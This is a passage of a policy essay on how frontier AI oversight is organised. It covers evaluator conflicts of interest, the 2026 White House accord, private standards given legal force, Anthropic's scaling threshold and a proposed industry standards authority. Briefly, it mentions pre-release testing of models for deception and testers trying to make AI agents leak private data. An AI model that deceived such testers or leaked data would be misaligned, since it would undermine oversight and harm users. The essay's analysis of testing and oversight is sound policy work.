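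Bak-Coleman gives two real examples. One member of the team behind METR's November report on Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, yet METR's checklist correctly recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. A researcher who had left OpenAI for METR was credited in a report assessing OpenAI, and that report's checklist did not mention the earlier job. Neither example shows that anyone softened a finding, and METR itself disclosed the job talks, which the checklist did not require. But a less scrupulous evaluator could complete the same checklist and leave such talks out.

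AEF-1's general duty to disclose relevant conflicts might cover these cases, but it relies on evaluators to recognise their own conflicts, and people who are confident of their integrity may see nothing to report. Adding a specific question about jobs, consulting and offers over the past few years would take almost no effort.

Donors' conflicts of interest are a harder problem. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Suppose a billionaire owns shares in an AI company and has a charity that pays an evaluator to examine it. The company has no control over the evaluator, as AEF-1 requires, but the evaluator's next grant would come from someone who would lose money after a damaging report. Evaluators that refuse AI companies' money need other funders, and barring every donor with technology shares might leave few. Requiring disclosure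 of these stakes would be more practical than a ban.

A competitor's money can bias an evaluator against the company it examines. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now examines OpenAI's models. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but its rule against control applies only to control by the company under evaluation. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

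The objection about future access is the most serious, because better disclosure would not remove the problem. An evaluator may worry that a company will not invite it back after a harsh report. That worry may affect the report's wording even if the company has made no threat and the evaluator does not notice the effect. AEF-1 binds evaluators, so it cannot force a company to keep admitting one it dislikes. A multi-year contract could help, as could a law like the one in Illinois, which will require annual independent audits from 2028. Even then, a company that could choose its auditor might replace a strict one, as the plants in Gujarat could.

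### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic also promised the US government that they would use outside examiners, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) is more critical, summarizing its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

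Under the accord, companies monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work. An independent committee of each company's board oversees the findings and the response. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord leaves a critical gap by not defining who is qualified to assess companies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality.

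Desai recommends minimum qualifications for assessors and, where appropriate, accreditation. She runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain from such rules. But the companies' conduct since September supports her argument. Anthropic mentioned the accord when it gave METR employee-like access, and OpenAI presented its narrower pilot as fulfilling the accord. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI fell short of Altman's personal pledge but finds it plausible that the pilot satisfies the accord.

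Desai also warns about assessors who helped design the controls they examine, much as UL's engineers sometimes suggested changes to products before testing them. A narrow audit can also mislead customers. If an auditor checks only whether outsiders can steal a model, and the company announces that it passed an independent audit, customers may assume the auditor also checked how the model behaves.

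In December the White House published deadlines for the companies' commitments. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that by 31 December each company will hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for those controls in place. An auditor who starts in early January may therefore have no standards to audit against, and the company being audited will set them. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

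## Laws that rely on privately written rules

Like the White House accord, many laws leave the details to private writers. Legislatures give privately written rules legal force in three main ways:

| Technique | Who writes the rule | What a firm must do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporation by reference | A standards body | Follow the rule | Cities that adopt the National Electrical Code |
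| Presumption of conformity | A standards body, at a government's request | Follow the rule, or show in another way that it complies with the law | Harmonised standards under the EU's AI Act |
| Self-written framework | The firm | Publish its own rule and keep to it | California's SB 53 |

Laws that rely on privately written rules differ in how much control they leave to public authorities. A city council can remove a clause from the electrical code before adopting it, but California lets an AI developer choose most of the content of its own rule.

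### Copying a private code into law

Through incorporation by reference, a law makes a private standard binding by naming it instead of reprinting it. According to *Statement of Jim Pauley* (Pauley, 2026), federal regulations alone contain more than 23,000 references to private standards. Pauley heads the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), which publishes the National Electrical Code.

The number is so high partly because federal policy favours private standards. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires agencies to use "voluntary consensus standards" unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical. The Act wrote into law a policy that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had already set out in Circular A-119. In the revised circular, OMB (2016) reminds agencies that they must report their reasons for using a government standard in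 place of a consensus one.

A consensus standard comes from a body with open and balanced procedures, much like those ANSI requires. But under the circular, these procedures are one factor among many, and an agency may use a private standard from a body that lacks them. The agency should also consider whether fees and other barriers keep small firms or public interest groups off the committee. Even if the committee is unbalanced, the agency has a strong reason to adopt a good standard, because it may otherwise have to write one itself.

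A law can also fall behind the private standards it adopts. Philadelphia's law uses the 2018 edition of the International Building Code, which relies on standards from the American Society for Testing and Materials (ASTM). ASTM has since updated nine of the ten standards at issue in a recent lawsuit. A builder there may therefore have to follow a version that ASTM has replaced.

### Charging people to read the law

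Standards bodies fund much of their work by selling copies of their standards. This is awkward once a standard has legal force, because people have to pay to find out what the law requires of them or rely on whatever free access the standards body chooses to offer.

American courts have disagreed about whether a standard keeps its copyright after a government adopts it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Copyright in Standards Incorporated by Reference into Law* (2025), a federal appeals court ruled in 2002 that model building codes enter the public domain when they become law. Two other appeals courts have held that adoption does not automatically end copyright.

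In the best-known case, ASTM, the NFPA and another body sued Public.Resource.Org in 2013. The nonprofit, which publishes legal materials, had put scans of standards online without permission. After the case went to the appeals court and back, the trial judge examined the standards one by one and found that posting a standard was "fair use", a permitted form of copying, if a law had incorporated it, and infringement otherwise (U.S. Copyright Office, 2023). In 2023 the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the finding of fair use, but its ruling covered only non-commercial posting and did not decide whether the standards were still under copyright.

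A second appeals court went a little further in April 2026, when it refused to make UpCodes take down ASTM's standards while ASTM's lawsuit continues (summarised in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Am. Soc’y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc*, 2026). UpCodes is a for-profit company that lets anyone with a free account read building codes and charges for extra tools. The judges thought UpCodes would probably win on fair use. But they did not know how much of ASTM's income came from standards that had become law, and they accepted that the public could suffer if ASTM lost so much money that it stopped updating them.

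Pauley's best argument is that if the NFPA could not sell copies of its standards, the industries they affect might have to pay for them, which would be "an obvious conflict of interest". The NFPA says it takes no money from those industries. The history of UL, which came to depend on manufacturers' fees, supports his argument. But the NFPA is less independent than he suggests. It does not pay the volunteers on its committees, so employers with a stake in a rule can still fund efforts to influence it, as the steel companies did in 1980.

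Pauley also insists that codes and standards "are not the law", because private authors wrote them before any government referred to them. That may be a good argument about authorship, but an electrician can still be fined for breaking a code or standard.

Congress has considered a compromise, the Pro Codes Act, which would let standards bodies keep their copyright if they made standards adopted into law free to read online. The bill fell short of the two-thirds majority it needed in a 2024 House vote, and senators reintroduced it in March 2026, according to IPWatchdog's *As ‘Pro Codes Act’ is Reintroduced, Opponents Warn of Threats* (2026). The NFPA, which already makes its standards free to read, supports the bill. ASME (2026), the engineers' society that writes the boiler code, told Congress that it would force nonprofits to give away their work.

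### Standards that create a presumption

The European Union usually puts general requirements in a law and asks private bodies to work out the details. Its AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as some used in workplaces and courts, in areas including risk management, data and human oversight. The remaining risk must be "acceptable", but the Act does not give a number or a test for this.

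In May 2023 the European Commission asked two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to fill in such gaps. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards. National standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR, then collect comments and vote. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished standard and, if it reflects the Act accurately, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. It becomes a harmonised standard, which gives a "presumption of conformity", only after that citation.

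Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. If the software follows the harmonised standard on data, the authorities must presume that it meets the Act's data requirements, to the extent that the standard covers them. The company may use another method, but then it has to show that the method meets those requirements. Most companies will probably follow the standard because it is easier. For most high-risk systems, the company also assesses its own compliance, so there may be no outside certifier.

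Before the AI Act, the EU used harmonised standards mainly for the safety of products such as toys and medical devices. A committee can specify how quickly a toy may burn, and a laboratory can test it. It is much harder to specify how much bias a hiring system may have, and engineers have no special authority to decide. Kris Shrishak, a researcher who took part in the standards work for years, expects a standard to list steps for detecting and reducing bias. In Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), he says a company could tick every box "and then the harm may still be there". The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, also concluded that neither the Act nor its standards were likely to settle such legal and political questions.

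In March 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that the Commission was wrong to refuse Public.Resource.Org and an Irish group, Right to Know, copies of four harmonised standards, mainly on toy safety. The Commission had refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. The court held that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that the public interest in reading them outweighed those commercial interests. Like the D.C. Circuit, it did not settle whether the standards were under copyright. It also did not order CEN and CENELEC to put them online, so a reader may still have to request a copy from the Commission.

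### Who writes Europe's AI standards

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people who appeared to be involved:

| Background | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
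| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Other | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together made up 55 per cent of the list. The list is incomplete, since the Commission counted more than 200 experts. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to think the list was biased, but it may overrepresent consultants, who look for clients on LinkedIn and so have more reason than trade union officials to advertise their committee work there. The exact share matters less because the Commission conceded that industry supplied most of the participants. It called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards, and said that civil society was better represented than in work on other safety laws.

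Large companies also have advantages that headcounts don't show. A multinational can join the national standards body of every country where it has an office. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who made much the same point and turned out to have the same manager. Four EU-funded organisations represent consumers, workers, small firms and the environment. They have a right to take part but no vote. In Britain's national committee on AI, 2 of the 89 members came from civil society.

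When Corporate Europe Observatory asked about secrecy, the Commission replied that transparency was a key principle of standardisation and part of CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct (*Response to Corporate Europe Observatory*, 2025). The same code forbids participants to reveal who else attended a meeting or whom they work for. Corporate Europe Observatory later complained to the European Ombudsman, who opened an inquiry (*How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*).

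None of this proves capture, because it does not show that any rule moved away from its purpose. The best test so far is the fight over ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. According to an expert who took part, large American technology companies pushed JTC 21 to adopt it. The standard defines risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act is about risk to people's health, safety and rights. Under that definition, a company could have weighed harm to the public against its own profits. After more than a year of argument, the committee agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where the Act required. The companies did not get what they wanted, although they may have benefited from the delay.

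### Late standards

The Commission wanted the standards finished in 2025. That October, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that, as an exceptional measure, the organisations could publish a draft without a final vote if national bodies approved it during the public enquiry. Any comments from the enquiry would be left for the next version. A standard may therefore take effect with a serious gap that a trade union identified during the enquiry. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the committee also set strict time limits for resolving comments.

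CEN approved EN 18286, the standard on quality management, in June 2026. CEN's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), lists it as not yet harmonised, so following it does not give a company the presumption of conformity. The draft on risk management, which must address what makes a risk acceptable, went out for enquiry only in May 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The committee has 18 published documents and 35 still in development, according to a factsheet on Luxembourg's Portail Qualité.

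The EU has meanwhile amended the law to postpone the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Enforcing requirements that companies did not yet know how to meet would have been harsh. But the delay also means that when a private committee is slow, the public may have to wait for protections its representatives have already passed into law.

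### Rules that a company writes for itself

The American states that regulate the most advanced AI have passed laws without waiting for a standards body to write the rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must each publish a safety framework that explains how they identify catastrophic risks, which thresholds they use, what they do to reduce the risks, and how they take account of existing standards and industry practice.

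The law lets the company set the thresholds and decide what happens when a model crosses one. But the company must follow the framework it publishes, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The company must also publish any important change to the framework, with its reasons.

A law that holds companies to their own safety frameworks can penalize the company that makes the stricter promise. Suppose company A promises to test every model for dangerous biological knowledge before its staff use it, and company B promises to do so "where appropriate". Both skip the test on the same model. A has broken its framework and may have to pay a penalty, while B probably hasn't broken its own. A's lawyers will probably suggest weakening the promise in the next version. Publishing the frameworks partly counteracts this, because customers, journalists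 and legislators can compare them, and B may have to explain why it promised less.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a similar design. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), large developers must publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million, or 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. The duty to report incidents may be the stricter part of both laws, because the legislatures defined what counts as an incident and a company cannot weaken that definition by rewriting its framework.

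*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, starting in 2028. Without an audit, a regulator might learn of a broken promise only from a whistleblower or an accident. But if the auditor measures each company against its own framework, a company whose framework requires little will pass easily.

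### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is an example of a rule that a company writes, interprets and applies itself. Anthropic first issued the policy in September 2023, before any of these state laws, and still calls it "a voluntary framework" (Anthropic, 2026). A promise in the policy is enforceable under SB 53 only if it is also part of the framework that Anthropic publishes under that law.

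One of the policy's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes this threshold as met when AI's help doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In a filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic first said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November 2026 it told investors that it had done so, citing "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress rather than what it had observed from current models. A day before the filing, Anthropic had concluded in its technical document for Claude Mythos 5.2, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold.

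The two statements are compatible, as Zinner points out, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. But they show how much room the rule leaves for judgement, since nobody can directly observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI. Five days before the filing, METR had estimated that the pace had roughly doubled, with about 80 per cent of the gain due to AI. On a simple reading, AI had raised the pace by a factor of about 1.8, though METR's margin of error was wide. Because that figure is just short of a doubling, a company that wanted to delay could have defended saying "not yet".

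Anthropic did not delay, which is some evidence that a company can apply its own rule even when that is inconvenient. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive had also called in September for the industry to slow down. Yet outsiders had no formal part in the decision. If the company had decided it had not met the threshold, METR could have published its disagreement but not overruled the company.

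Anthropic can also change the rule. Three new versions of the policy took effect within ten weeks, on 29 April, 26 May and 8 July 2026. The company publishes each one with the changes marked. Frequent revision is reasonable when the technology changes so quickly, and the NFPA's cycle of three to five years would be far too slow. But a city that dislikes a new edition of the electrical code can keep the old one, while nobody outside Anthropic can choose to keep an earlier version of its policy.

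### Whether law lends legitimacy or borrows it

According to one argument, law lends legitimacy to private rules because the people who must obey the rules can vote out the lawmakers who adopt them. A householder who rewires a kitchen never agreed to the NFPA's procedures and may never have heard of it. If anyone has a right to impose the electrical code on her, it is the city council, which she can vote out and which can amend the code. On this view the private committee only gives advice, however good, and the council's vote to adopt the code supplies the input legitimacy that the committee lacks.

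Pauley argues the opposite. Governments "rely on these standards because they work", he told Congress, and insurers and builders used many of them before any law required it. A council would have the right to write its own electrical code, but electricians would have little reason to trust it. He cites a 54 per cent fall in fires since 1980, though that figure doesn't isolate the effect of the codes, since people also smoke less and own more smoke alarms. But his argument depends only on lawmakers and the trade believing the committee is competent, and they evidently do.

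Both arguments are right for electrical wiring, because they concern different things. The law gained credibility from the engineers' reputation for knowing what causes fires, and it made their rules binding on people who had never accepted them. By the time most cities adopted the code, it had a record they could examine.

Europe's AI standards have no such record. JTC 21 is writing them because the Act depends on them, and companies will follow them largely because the Act rewards compliance. Legislators left the difficult questions to the committee, citing its expertise, but experts can know how to measure bias without knowing how much to allow. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* reports a similar objection from the legal scholar Karen Yeung and the consultant Patricia Shaw, who argue that the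 process lacks public scrutiny and accountability. The arrangement adds little legitimacy to either the law or the committee if each relies on the other's standing.

The Commission's review could break the circle if the Commission is willing to reject a standard, and there are some signs that it is. It said openly that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit the Act, and it confirmed that the consultancy EY, which had assessed earlier standards and has staff on JTC 21, would not assess these. California has no comparable step. SB 53 lets a company rely on a safety framework without state approval, so the company can truthfully say that it has published a framework as the law requires, even though no public official has judged whether the framework would keep anyone safe.

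## Standards bodies proposed for frontier AI

When each AI developer writes its own safety framework, a company can gain an advantage by promising less than its competitors. A common set of rules would remove that advantage, and in 2026 several leading developers called for one. The best-known proposals were modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers.

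### How FINRA works

FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that makes and enforces rules for its members. According to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024), Congress requires securities traders to join a registered association, and FINRA is the only one. A firm therefore cannot escape FINRA's rules by resigning unless it also gives up the business. If a broker makes needless trades in a retired client's account to earn commissions, FINRA can inspect the firm's records and fine it. The firm can appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises FINRA, and then to a federal court.

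FINRA drafts its own rules, but they take effect only if the SEC approves them. The SEC can also "abrogate, add to, and delete from" the rules (Thomas 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*), though it rarely edits them. FINRA's board has 10 governors from the industry and 12 public governors, who must have no material business relationship with a member firm.

Government supervision also helps FINRA in court. Under American constitutional law, Congress may not give a private body regulatory power unless a public authority has the final say. In 2024 an appeals court relied on this principle to stop FINRA from expelling a firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A district judge later dismissed Alpine's broader challenge to FINRA's existence, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*.

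FINRA's members fund it through fees, and it receives no taxpayers' money, according to FINRA's *Financial Reports and Policies*. The fees rise with a firm's income and trading, and Investment Executive's *Brokers to get US$100-million rebate* gives the annual minimum as $1,200. FINRA (2026) reported that its operating revenue grew by $43.5 million, or 2.7 per cent, in 2025, which implies a total of about $1.65 billion. Fines came to $74.2 million, according to FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*. FINRA limits its spending of fines to purposes such as educating investors and training staff, so it has less reason to punish firms just to balance its budget.

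### From Hassabis's essay to a private plan

In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable two of its models. OpenAI significantly changed a model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies thought the government had overreacted, according to a Bloomberg report republished in Claims Journal (2026). After that, predictable rules had some appeal for developers, even if the rules were strict.

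On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He proposed a body like FINRA, under federal oversight and funded mostly by industry, to test "frontier" models, meaning the most capable ones. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and a threshold score on each.
2. A developer whose model reaches the thresholds becomes a "Frontier Lab".
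3. The lab gives the body its next model up to 30 days before release.
4. The body, federal agencies and national laboratories test the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs of deception.
5. Labs take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests have proved reliable, a frontier model has to pass them before its developer can release it in the United States.

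The developers would help design the first tests, but Hassabis wanted the body to write its own secret tests later. He told Axios that the body should also be able to coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

Hassabis expected the title of Frontier Lab to carry prestige, which might attract developers while the scheme is voluntary. But once review is compulsory, developers would have a reason to keep their scores just below the thresholds. Established companies might also want the thresholds set where they cause rivals the most trouble. Mark Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate who had proposed an AI equivalent of FINRA in April, would therefore let the supervising agency decide who counts as a frontier developer. He would start with developers of models trained using at least 10²⁶ computing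 operations, the figure California uses.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI agreed with Hassabis on outside testing before release and on a single American-led system. Within days of the essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would answer to the SEC. Bloomberg's anonymous sources did not specify who would pay for the regulator or what it would test.

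The federal plan then stalled. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, the White House had drafted an executive order, but Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed new rules. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more. This account also relies on unnamed sources.

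### What the three companies reportedly plan

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Most of the details come from anonymous sources. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to start by the end of the year or early in 2027. The body is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

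Its reported tasks are to:

- support outside testing of models before release
- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- turn the developers' existing voluntary promises into specific practices
- set qualifications for independent auditors.

The qualifications for auditors could fill a gap in the White House accord, which doesn't define who is competent to assess a company. The rules for reporting incidents would matter most in places without a law like California's or New York's.

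The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already tests some, but members of the group doubted that it had the resources to do all the testing needed. Membership was also undecided, though the group did not expect Meta or most developers of open-weight models to be part of the first round of assessments. Stan (2026) adds in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that SAFA's enforcement powers had not been set out. By early December the companies had apparently not announced a launch.

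The candidates under discussion show how hard it is to find people without ties to the industry. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI until June, about becoming chief executive. Beth Barnes, who runs the evaluator METR, was a possible scientific adviser. If she took the post, she would advise the body that decides who qualifies as an auditor. But Li notes that the group had not formally approached everyone on its list.

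The industry already has a joint safety body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded in 2023. It publishes guidance and helps members share information about risks. The planners want SAFA to have more power to implement standards, including a direct role in testing. One person who had worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and politicians sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new organisation, and doubted that another one would solve the problem.

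### What SAFA would lack

| Feature | FINRA | SAFA, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory | Undecided, with no law to compel it |
| Funding | Members' fees | Not reported; Hassabis expected mostly industry money |
| Board | 12 public governors, 10 from industry | Undecided |
| Approval of rules | SEC | No government approval |
| Inspection | FINRA examines members | Outside testers, possibly SAFA as well |
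| Penalties | Fines and, with SEC review, expulsion | Not set out |
| Appeals | SEC, then federal court | Not reported |

SAFA could copy some of these features without help from Congress. It could give outsiders most of the seats on its board, publish its drafts, and hear appeals through a separate panel. It could also fine its members if they signed contracts allowing it to.

But compulsory membership requires a law, and this is probably the most important omission. A company that expects a large fine, or a long delay to a profitable model, can leave a voluntary body. SAFA would therefore face the problem that the Forest Stewardship Council had in Canada, where companies left when the rules became too strict. Expulsion is also a weak threat if the company can go on selling its model. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for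 Democracy and Technology says that outside testers cannot change a company's behaviour by themselves. Among other things, she wants companies to be obliged to fix the faults that testers find.

Supervision matters nearly as much, and would matter even more if membership became compulsory. A private body that could exclude companies from the market, with no public agency to overrule it, would be tempting to capture. Supervision also gives a slow committee a reason to act. Under Thomas's plan, the agency could set a deadline for a rule on a particular danger and write the rule itself if the industry's answer was inadequate. SAFA's members could postpone a difficult rule for years without an agency stepping in to write it.

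Large customers could supply some of the missing pressure. If banks refused to buy models that had not passed SAFA's tests, leaving SAFA could cost a developer those sales. The federal government could do the same through its purchases, as Thomas suggests, and wouldn't need a new law to start.

### The charge of a cartel

In September, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails, but wrote that "the dispute is over who writes them, who gets to participate."

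Large developers could use a standards body against smaller ones by demanding something they already have, such as a big security department. The steel companies in the Allied Tube case kept a competitor's product out of the electrical code more crudely, by paying people to vote. Large developers could also agree on a lenient rule and call it industry best practice. Thomas argues that members want their rivals scrutinised, so some company will usually favour enforcing any given rule. That is plausible when a rule costs one company much more than another, but not when a strict rule would be expensive for all of them.

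A coordinated slowdown raises the most obvious legal problem. Competitors who agree to delay new products are restricting output, even if they have good reasons. Thomas would have Congress exempt cooperation on safety from antitrust law. Until then, he suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act, which can protect certain voluntary agreements between companies from antitrust claims. SAFA would have neither protection if the companies set it up themselves. The plan that dropped government oversight is therefore more open to Gomez's charge than the one Hassabis published.

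Gomez could be right about participation even though Cohere sells models and has its own interest in avoiding rules that Google finds easy to follow. Hassabis's answer was to put independent experts and representatives of open-source developers on the board, and to let any organisation become a Frontier Lab by building a good enough model. These safeguards are reasonable if they remain in SAFA, although being free to join later is less valuable if the founders have already written the rules.

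### Small developers and open models

As with forest audits, some compliance costs don't depend on the size of the company. Suppose the tests and paperwork keep ten specialists busy for a year. Thomas puts the pay of a very good AI engineer at roughly $1 million, so at that rate the work would cost $10 million. That is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a developer that takes in $10 billion, but 20 per cent for one that takes in $50 million. FINRA's fees take account of a firm's size, but a small broker still has to pay someone to understand the rules.

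Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which would spare most startups and universities. Thomas adds that anyone training a frontier model already spends so much on computing that taking part costs little by comparison. This is a good answer for now. It would be weaker if a small team found a cheap way to build a model with dangerous abilities, because Hassabis's benchmarks would apply to the model regardless of its cost. Exempting that team would be hard to justify on safety grounds, so it would be better to help it pay for the tests.

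Hassabis wants developers to work with the standards body on critical faults that appear after release, which would be harder for developers of open-weight models. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change it quickly, but the developer of an open model cannot recall the copies people have downloaded. A rule that required every fault to be fixed within a week might therefore exclude open models without mentioning them. Excluding them might be right if the fault were very dangerous. As with plastic conduit, the exclusion alone wouldn't show whether the rule was meant to improve safety or limit competition.

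Thomas proposes a public register of approved open models, which the supervising agency would test at public expense so that each user would not have to repeat the same tests. An American business that used one would have to declare that it had not weakened the model's safeguards. But his scheme would give the developers of those models no vote on the rules, which is close to what Gomez objects to.

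### FINRA's own record

Critics of self-regulation can also point to FINRA's declining enforcement. According to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026), FINRA brought 431 disciplinary cases in 2025, down from 552 in 2024 and more than 1,300 in 2015. It also gave its members $150 million in rebates in 2025, about twice what it imposed in fines.

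Neither figure is proof that FINRA has become lenient. Brokers may behave better than they did ten years ago, or FINRA may bring fewer but more important cases. The rebates came in a year when busy markets had raised its fee income, and a nonprofit has good reason to return a surplus. But FINRA could have spent some of that money on more inspections, which the members who received the rebates would rarely have requested.

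FINRA's defenders usually point out that its public governors outnumber its industry governors and that the SEC can step in. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* raises a doubt even about the public governors, because their own interests can change and gradually pull a board away from the public's. It also compares AI developers that pay their evaluators with bond issuers that paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. If self-regulation has a disappointing record in finance, where a federal agency oversees it, SAFA's founders need a good explanation of why it would work better in AI without that oversight.

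### Who has the skills

Their best explanation is that few people outside the companies know how to test these models, and that the tests need a lot of computing power. Congress does not normally let civil servants earn $1 million a year, so a body with the industry's money could hire people whom CAISI cannot afford. It could also update its tests every few months, as Hassabis wants, without waiting for a government agency's formal procedures.

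The argument supports funding the body with industry money and consulting the companies' engineers, but not giving the companies control of the rules. Thomas would raise the money through a levy on the firms that provide computing power, so that no developer could threaten to withhold its share. The Council on Foreign Relations' experts go further and want only neutral sources to fund the work of defining "safe", while AI companies pay for shared testing equipment. Developers could then pay for the expensive part without buying influence over the definition.

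Elon Musk suggested in September that the leading American and Chinese companies should test one another's models before release. Competitors have the skills to find faults and a motive to look hard for them. But a company would also learn its rivals' secrets, and two companies that test each other repeatedly may both become lenient. A central tester avoids these problems, but experts at the Council on Foreign Relations warn that a body with early access to every company's best model would be an extremely attractive target for spies.

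### Rules from a stock exchange

The Long-Term Stock Exchange, a small American exchange, has proposed standards that would require annual independent examination of companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, and public reporting on them (*Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC*, press release, Traders Magazine, 1 December 2026).

The exchange is also a self-regulatory organisation, with authority over the companies whose shares it lists, according to LTSE's *Regulation Resources*. It must file a proposed rule with the SEC, which publishes it for comment. In 2019 the exchange proposed that listed companies publish policies on their long-term plans, and the SEC published its *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change to Adopt Rule 14.425* (2019) only 13 days after the filing.

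These proposals would therefore get the public review that SAFA's rules would not. But an AI developer that dislikes the rules can list its shares on a larger exchange without them, and one that never sells shares to the public would not face them at all. The exchange might still influence others if investors came to expect the same reports everywhere. As with the Illinois audits, much would depend on whether the examiner applied an outside standard or only the company's own policy.

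### Certification tied to insurance

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American startup, wrote AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that businesses use or sell. An auditor checks a business's safeguards, and testers try to make the agent misbehave, for example by revealing private data. Certification is meant to help the business get insurance against losses the agent causes. This resembles the arrangement under which fire insurers funded UL's first tests.

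The resemblance is closest if the organization that sets the requirements also pays the claims. If a firm writes the standard and earns a commission on each policy while another company bears the losses, it has more reason to want many certificates than to want accurate tests. It would still suffer eventually if its insurance partners lost money and left.

### Who pays if the standard is too weak

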